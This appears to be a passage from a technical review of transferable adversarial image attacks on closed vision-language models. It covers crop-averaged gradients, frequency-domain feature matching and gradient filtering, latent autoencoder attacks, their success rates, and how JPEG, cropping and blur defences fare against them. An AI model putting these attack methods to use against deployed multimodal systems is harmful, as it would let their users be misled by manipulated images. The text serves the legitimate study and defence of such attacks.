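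Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found a weakness in the cropping itself. Gradients from two crops were almost at right angles even when the crops shared most of their pixels. A vision transformer cuts its input along a fixed grid, so a shift of a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. Their M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of $K$ crops at each step. If a single gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the crop-specific parts of different gradients have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, the variance of the average is at most

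$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, the variance falls to 19% of its original value. M-Attack-V2 also matches a few extra photographs that resemble the target. This is a small step from using one example towards using many, similar to the step from the Activation Attack to the Feature Distribution Attack.

At a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack-V2 raised the attack success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures come from 100 image pairs, and repeated tests vary a lot. The full attack reached 76% on GPT-6 Luna in one comparison and 58% in another, apparently with the same settings.

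### Frequency-regularised alignment

In May 2026, Yuan, Mao and colleagues introduced FRA-Attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. It uses frequency filters to emphasise high frequencies in the features and low frequencies in the gradient.

For the features, the attack treats the $P$ patch vectors as a sequence and applies the DCT along it, without the scaling factors, to get components $F_0, \dots, F_{P-1}$. $F_0$ is the sum of all patch vectors, so it reflects what the patches have in common, while the components with higher $k$ reflect how they differ. For example, with four patches and one feature each, the sequences (2, 2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 8) both give $F_0 = 8$, but only the second, where one patch stands out, has other nonzero components. Yuan and colleagues argue that the summary vector already covers the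 low frequencies and that the high frequencies locate the subject. They drop the ten lowest-frequency components, keep the ten strongest of the rest and match them to those of the target image with Jia and colleagues' transport method.

"High frequency" is a loose term here. One of the encoders uses 196 patches, so dropping ten components still leaves 95% of the components. Vision transformers also normally list patches row by row, so in a 14 by 14 grid, a difference between the left and right halves of the image repeats every 14 patches. That puts it near $k=28$, in the high band, while an equally coarse difference between the top and bottom halves falls near $k=1$, in the low band.

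The evidence that this band locates the subject is heat maps for six image pairs, in which the band's energy concentrates on objects such as a clock tower and a fire hydrant. Moving the cut-off between 5 and 20 changed average success by less than one point. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as showing that the two bands are well separated, but it could also mean that the choice of band hardly matters. They do not report matching the low band instead, which would test whether the choice matters.

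The second filter acts on the gradient with respect to the pixels. It multiplies each two-dimensional DCT coefficient by

$$\phi(d) = (1-d)^{p},$$

where $d$ runs from 0 for the constant part to 1 for the highest frequency. At the chosen setting, $p=1.5$, a coefficient at $d=0.25$ keeps 65% of its size and one at $d=0.75$ keeps 12.5%. The filter reweights frequencies, whereas the mask of Sharma and colleagues removed some entirely. As with other gradient filters, the sign step afterwards can bring back fine patterns.

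Yuan and colleagues justify this filter by saying that the part of the gradient specific to the surrogate lies mostly in the high frequencies. They cite a paper on prompt learning for this and do not measure it. Comparing the gradients of several encoders, one frequency band at a time, would be a direct check. Their test of filter strengths gives indirect evidence, averaged over six victims and 100 image pairs:

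| No filter | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 | p = 2.5 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.8% | 60.5% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 63.0% | 57.0% | 53.5% |

A moderate filter helps, but the strongest filter does 9 points worse than no filter. Some of the middle- or high-frequency content it suppresses is therefore useful for transfer.

### What each part adds

The main comparison used 1,000 image pairs, 300 steps, a perturbation budget of 16, a threshold of 0.5 and GPT-4o as the judge. Three CLIP encoders served as surrogates.

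| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4% | 49.2% | 26.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 27.3% | 51.3% | 30.9% |
| M-Attack-V2, without extra target images | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% |
| FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| FRA-Attack without the gradient filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| FRA-Attack without the high-frequency matching | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% |

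FRA-Attack had the highest success on 14 of 15 victims, a consistent lead over this version of M-Attack-V2. Yuan and colleagues switched off M-Attack-V2's extra target images to keep to one target per attack, and used their own three encoders instead of the four that Zhao, Li and colleagues chose. The comparison of the two objectives is fair, but it does not show whether FRA-Attack would beat the full M-Attack-V2.

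Removing either frequency component lowered FRA-Attack's success rate by 3 to 6 points on GPT-5.4 and Claude. On Gemini, the attack did better without the gradient filter, although Yuan and colleagues describe the filter's effect there as a marginal gain. Using one surrogate encoder instead of three lowered the success rate far more, to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini.

Versions of the victim models that reason before answering were about as vulnerable, at 46.1%, 74.0% and 51.0%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the model's perception of the image before reasoning starts. Li and colleagues had found the same for earlier models.

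FRA-Attack's success rate depends on the threshold as much as M-Attack's did. On Claude Opus 4.6, it is 94.2% at a threshold of 0.3 and 12.1% at 0.9. The lowest threshold also seems to produce false successes on some victim models. Four older attacks that scored at most 11% on the other open models reached 54 to 68% on Gemma 3. The judge may find a common theme in Gemma's descriptions even when an attack has no effect. A test on unaltered photographs would show whether this happens.

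### Simple defences

Yuan and colleagues also ran a test on 100 image pairs, processing the altered images before giving them to the victim models. Each cell gives the success of M-Attack-V2, then FRA-Attack.

| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 70.7% / 80% | 35% / 48% | 45% / 55% |
| Cropping the edges and enlarging | 67% / 83% | 47% / 59% | 51% / 63% |
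| Light Gaussian blur | 21% / 29% | 5% / 3% | 13% / 22% |

In a separate test on 100 pairs without a defence, FRA-Attack reached 82%, 43% and 55%. JPEG compression and cropping therefore barely protected against it, while the blur prevented most of its successes.

Yuan and colleagues attribute FRA-Attack's lead under these defences to its lower-frequency perturbations, which a low-pass filter damages less. The effect of the blur is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The blur has a standard deviation of only half a pixel. In a single row of pixels, a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel keeps 57% of its amplitude, and smoother patterns keep more. If such a mild filter stops most of the attacks, the perturbations probably still depend on fine detail.

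### Frequencies in attacks on image classifiers

Work on image classifiers had already combined features and frequencies. In 2024, Weng, Luo and Li extended feature mixing in *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability*. Mixing clean features into those of the whole altered image worked better against ordinary networks, while mixing them into the features of the image's low-frequency part worked better against defended networks. This matches the split that Sharma and colleagues found in 2019. Because the two kinds of mixing interfered with each other, the method computes them in separate stages and combines their gradients.

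Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, tested only untargeted attacks and applied no frequency filter to the pixels. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a small code and reconstructs it. The attack changes the code $z$ and lets the decoder produce the altered image. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[J(t(\mathrm{Dec}(z)),\, y)\big] - \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\, |\mathrm{Dec}(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon\big),$$

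where $J$ is the surrogate's cross-entropy for the correct class $y$, $t$ is a random resize and crop, and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The second term penalises changes beyond the budget but does not forbid them.

The researchers expected the decoder to turn small changes in the code into smooth changes in the picture. They measured the perturbations for 100 images and found a larger share of their energy at low frequencies than in earlier attacks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled four transformers on 86.5% of images on average, compared with 72.8% for the best earlier method. It did slightly worse than the best earlier attack on the four convolutional victim models. It did better than earlier attacks against all five defences tested, averaging 70.8% compared with 47.9%.

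These leads come with larger perturbations. The peak signal-to-noise ratio falls as the root-mean-square change grows, and a budget of 16 ensures a ratio of at least 24 decibels. Shaar and colleagues report an average of 22.3 decibels, or a change of about 20, so at least some of their images exceed the budget. Compressing and reconstructing a photograph without any attack already gives 26 decibels, or a change of about 13.

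An ablation by Shaar and colleagues also complicates the case for perturbing low frequencies. Smoothing the change to the code at regular intervals, which suppresses fine artefacts, lowered average success from 96.8% to 82.0%. The smoothing also made the perturbations smaller, so the loss of fine detail may explain only part of the drop. They acknowledge that their method may exclude effective high-frequency changes.

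### Do high frequencies help or hurt?

Some of the disagreement arises because the attacks filter different signals. Yuan and colleagues favour high frequencies across patches and suppress them across pixels. These two parts can work together because a feature that alternates between neighbouring patches 16 pixels wide repeats only every 32 pixels, and the gradient filter keeps over 90% of a pixel pattern's strength at that scale. However, each patch vector may still depend on fine texture inside its patch.

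The remaining dispute is about fine detail in the pixels. Yuan and colleagues treat it mainly as noise from the surrogate, and Shaar and colleagues argue that smooth perturbations transfer because they are smooth. Yet Yuan's attack became weaker under strong filtering, and so did Shaar's when its perturbations were smoothed. Both results suggest that fine detail helps an attack somewhat, even if the attack benefits from having less of it.

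The answer may also depend on the victim model. Li and colleagues removed one encoder at a time from M-Attack. Removing the encoder with the smallest patches, which they associate with fine detail, reduced success on GPT-4o from 95% to 66%. Success on Claude 3.5 depended more on the encoder with the largest patches, and fell from 26% to 3% without it. The encoders also differ in size and training data, so patch size may not be the cause.

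One could distinguish between these explanations by applying each of Sharma and colleagues' four masks to the perturbation while keeping the feature loss and surrogates the same. None of these newer studies reports such a test.
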